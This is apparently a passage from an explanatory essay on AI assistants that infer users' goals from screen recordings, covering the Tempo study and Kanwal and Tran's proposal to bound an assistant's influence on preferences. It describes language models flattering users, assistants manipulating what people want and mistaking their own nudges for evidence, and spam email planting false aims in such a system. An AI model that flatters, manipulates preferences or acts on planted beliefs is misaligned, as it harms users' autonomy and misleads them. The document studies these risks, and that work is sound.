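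One participant was developing a computer game. The version without a hierarchy described his activity as refining how the game felt to play by testing it repeatedly. The full version gave a possible reason for that activity, which was to establish a professional identity outside his degree.

This is the best evidence so far that intermediate levels help a system infer why people do things, but nobody tested a version with the self-description and no hierarchy. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.79 and 0.07, since neither of those versions had the self-description, and we can't tell how much of that difference a self-description alone would have closed. The version without a hierarchy was also limited to the past observations that fit into the model's input, so some of the benefit may have come from having a summary of the whole week rather than from ordering means and ends.

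The participants also edited their strivings in two ways, once seeing each striving with the hierarchy of activities and actions behind it, and once seeing it with a pile of screenshots. They rated editing with the hierarchy 0.969 points higher on average. With the hierarchy, 93% said they could understand why the system had inferred each goal, compared with 43% with the screenshots. The strivings came from different versions of the system, so some of this difference may reflect better strivings. Two people preferred the screenshots, partly because they were simpler.

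The study had only 14 participants, most of them academics who used language models every day, so the averages could easily be different in another group. All of them had agreed to let a program record their screens, which many people would refuse. One week is too short to show that a striving lasts, although participants rated the strivings as ongoing patterns in their lives. Participants edited the strivings only once, so the study doesn't show whether corrections improve later inferences.

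### When people agree with what they read

Even a large study of this kind would depend on people being able to recognise their own aims. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but couldn't replace it, saying, "I don't really know what the goal is myself," and wanted Tempo to suggest several alternatives. That would make correction easier but bring back the problem with the Delft study's structured questions, whose lists of options people found incomplete.

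People may also accept descriptions too readily. One participant said the strivings felt as if they came "from someone who knew me". Sapkota and colleagues report that several people accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they liked what they read. They mention that language models tend to produce what users want to hear. They also mention the Barnum effect, in which people take a vague description of personality to be uniquely true of them. For example, "Dedicated to meaningful work and close relationships" would suit most readers.

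The full version of Tempo also had the advantage of being able to repeat what people had written on the form. But the versions that weren't given the form scored almost the same for accuracy, so repetition can't explain most of the agreement. Flattery could still explain some of the agreement in all three versions. A good test would be to mix in strivings inferred for other participants and see how many of these each person accepted as their own.

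The form also caused some mistakes. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." Another thought that Tempo had read too much into ordinary actions because of the answers on the form. In Bayesian terms, the self-description was a prior so strong that almost any behaviour seemed to confirm it. Leaving out the form would avoid this error, but people would then have nowhere to mention things that don't show up on a screen.

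Much of life doesn't show up there. Participants said that relationships and health were central to their goals, but the strivings were mostly about work. If someone phones her mother every day from the kitchen, Tempo may infer that she has no interest in her family. One participant pointed out that the system would also need information about their life before they owned the laptop.

Some participants changed their behaviour because Tempo was recording them. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. These changes are errors in a record of what people normally do, but they may be clues to what people aspire to. A man who blocks WhatsApp only when someone is watching has shown that he thinks he ought to use it less, or at least that he wants others to think he does. An observer can't tell which, but his usual behaviour would have revealed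 neither. A few participants became less aware of the recording over the week, and one forgot about it entirely, so these clues may not last.

### An assistant that creates the aim

Reading an inferred aim can also change a person. One participant said that a version of Tempo used words they would never have chosen for themselves, but "that I should consider using in the future". Their agreement doesn't show whether Tempo discovered something true about them or gave them a new idea of who they were.

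Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this happens whenever a system tries to find out what people want, because people partly form their preferences as they answer. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Likewise, asking "Would you like to be fitter?" rather than "Would you give up three evenings a week to run?" could affect whether someone decides they want to run. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for someone who agrees to take up running only to be polite.

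The effect is stronger if the assistant acts on what it has inferred. Sapkota and colleagues built a prototype coach that uses Tempo's hierarchy to look for neglected pursuits. When Sapkota tried it before a deadline, it told him he was spending less time on his relationships and suggested calling someone at home for 15 minutes before ordering his late-night food. This is sensible advice if he wants to keep in touch with his family. But if Tempo had inferred his aims wrongly, the coach might have persuaded him that he was neglecting something he had never set out to do.

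An assistant can then mistake its own influence for evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a woman wants to be a runner. It assumes that people with this aim run on one evening in 10, and people without it on one in 1,000. It sends her a reminder, and she goes for a run. If it ignores the reminder, the likelihood ratio is 100 and its estimate rises to about 92%. But if people with and without the aim are equally likely to run after a reminder, the run is not evidence of her aim and the estimate should stay at 10%. An assistant that makes this mistake will send more reminders, which may lead to more runs and make it even more confident.

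Other people could exploit this. Sapkota and colleagues note earlier work showing that a spam email could change what such a system believed about its user. Someone selling running shoes could try to plant the aim and rely on the assistant to act on it.

Kanwal and Tran describe the dynamic reward Markov decision process, a model by Carroll and colleagues (2024) in which the reward function is part of the state, rather than fixed as in an ordinary Markov decision process. An assistant's actions can therefore change what a person wants as well as her circumstances, so the designer has to choose which of the person's reward functions the assistant should serve.

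Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods make this choice implicitly. IRL favours the preferences a person had when demonstrating the behaviour. Training a system on people's ratings of its answers favours what they think after the interaction. Recommender systems tend to favour whatever holds a person's attention now. Depending on the choice, an assistant may manipulate a person into wanting something easier to provide, hold her to preferences she would have outgrown, or take such care not to influence her that it is hardly any use.

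They also consider a cautious rule, under which an assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. In the earlier concert example, going was worth −2 to the woman as she was and 3 to the music lover she might become, while staying at home was worth 0. The rule therefore forbids the assistant to encourage her to go, even if she hopes to come to love music. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations.

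They propose to limit an assistant's influence without trying to eliminate it. Their model tracks the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here a is the assistant's action and m is the way it presents information and asks questions. The preferences θ have several layers, from momentary wants to goals, commitments and values. The assistant tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

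- Inner coherence: it should not create lasting conflict between the layers, for example by encouraging a woman to train so much that she neglects the family she wanted to stay healthy for.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she should not regret what happened.
- Bounded influence: it should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, so it can't exaggerate the dangers of sitting still to get her running.
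- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

The function d measures the distance between the two sets of preferences, and B is the total influence allowed. A separate limit applies to the change at any single step.

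Whether the constraint allows an assistant to help the smoker who has tried to quit three times depends on the baseline. Without an assistant, he probably goes on smoking and craving cigarettes. If that is the baseline, help that freed him from the craving would count as a large influence, and the constraint might forbid it. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction. They suggest that a human tutor could be the standard in education, and a good doctor might serve for the smoker. But choosing that baseline means deciding in advance that he would be better off not wanting to smoke.

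The proposal is a sketch, with no experiments and no values for the limits. According to the proposal, each of these choices involves a judgment about which changes in a person are acceptable. Reflective endorsement is especially easy for an assistant to satisfy in the wrong way, because the assistant helped shape the person who looks back at the end.

Suppose the man who would like to know Greek tells an assistant, out of politeness, that he wants to study it, and the assistant sends him a short lesson every morning. He does the lessons because they are there, and two years later he loves Greek and is grateful. The lessons may well have been good for him. But the assistant was wrong to infer at the start that he wanted to study Greek, and his gratitude doesn't change that, because the lessons created the aim. The smoker's aim to quit is easier to trust, since he had thrown his cigarettes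 away three times before any assistant asked about it.
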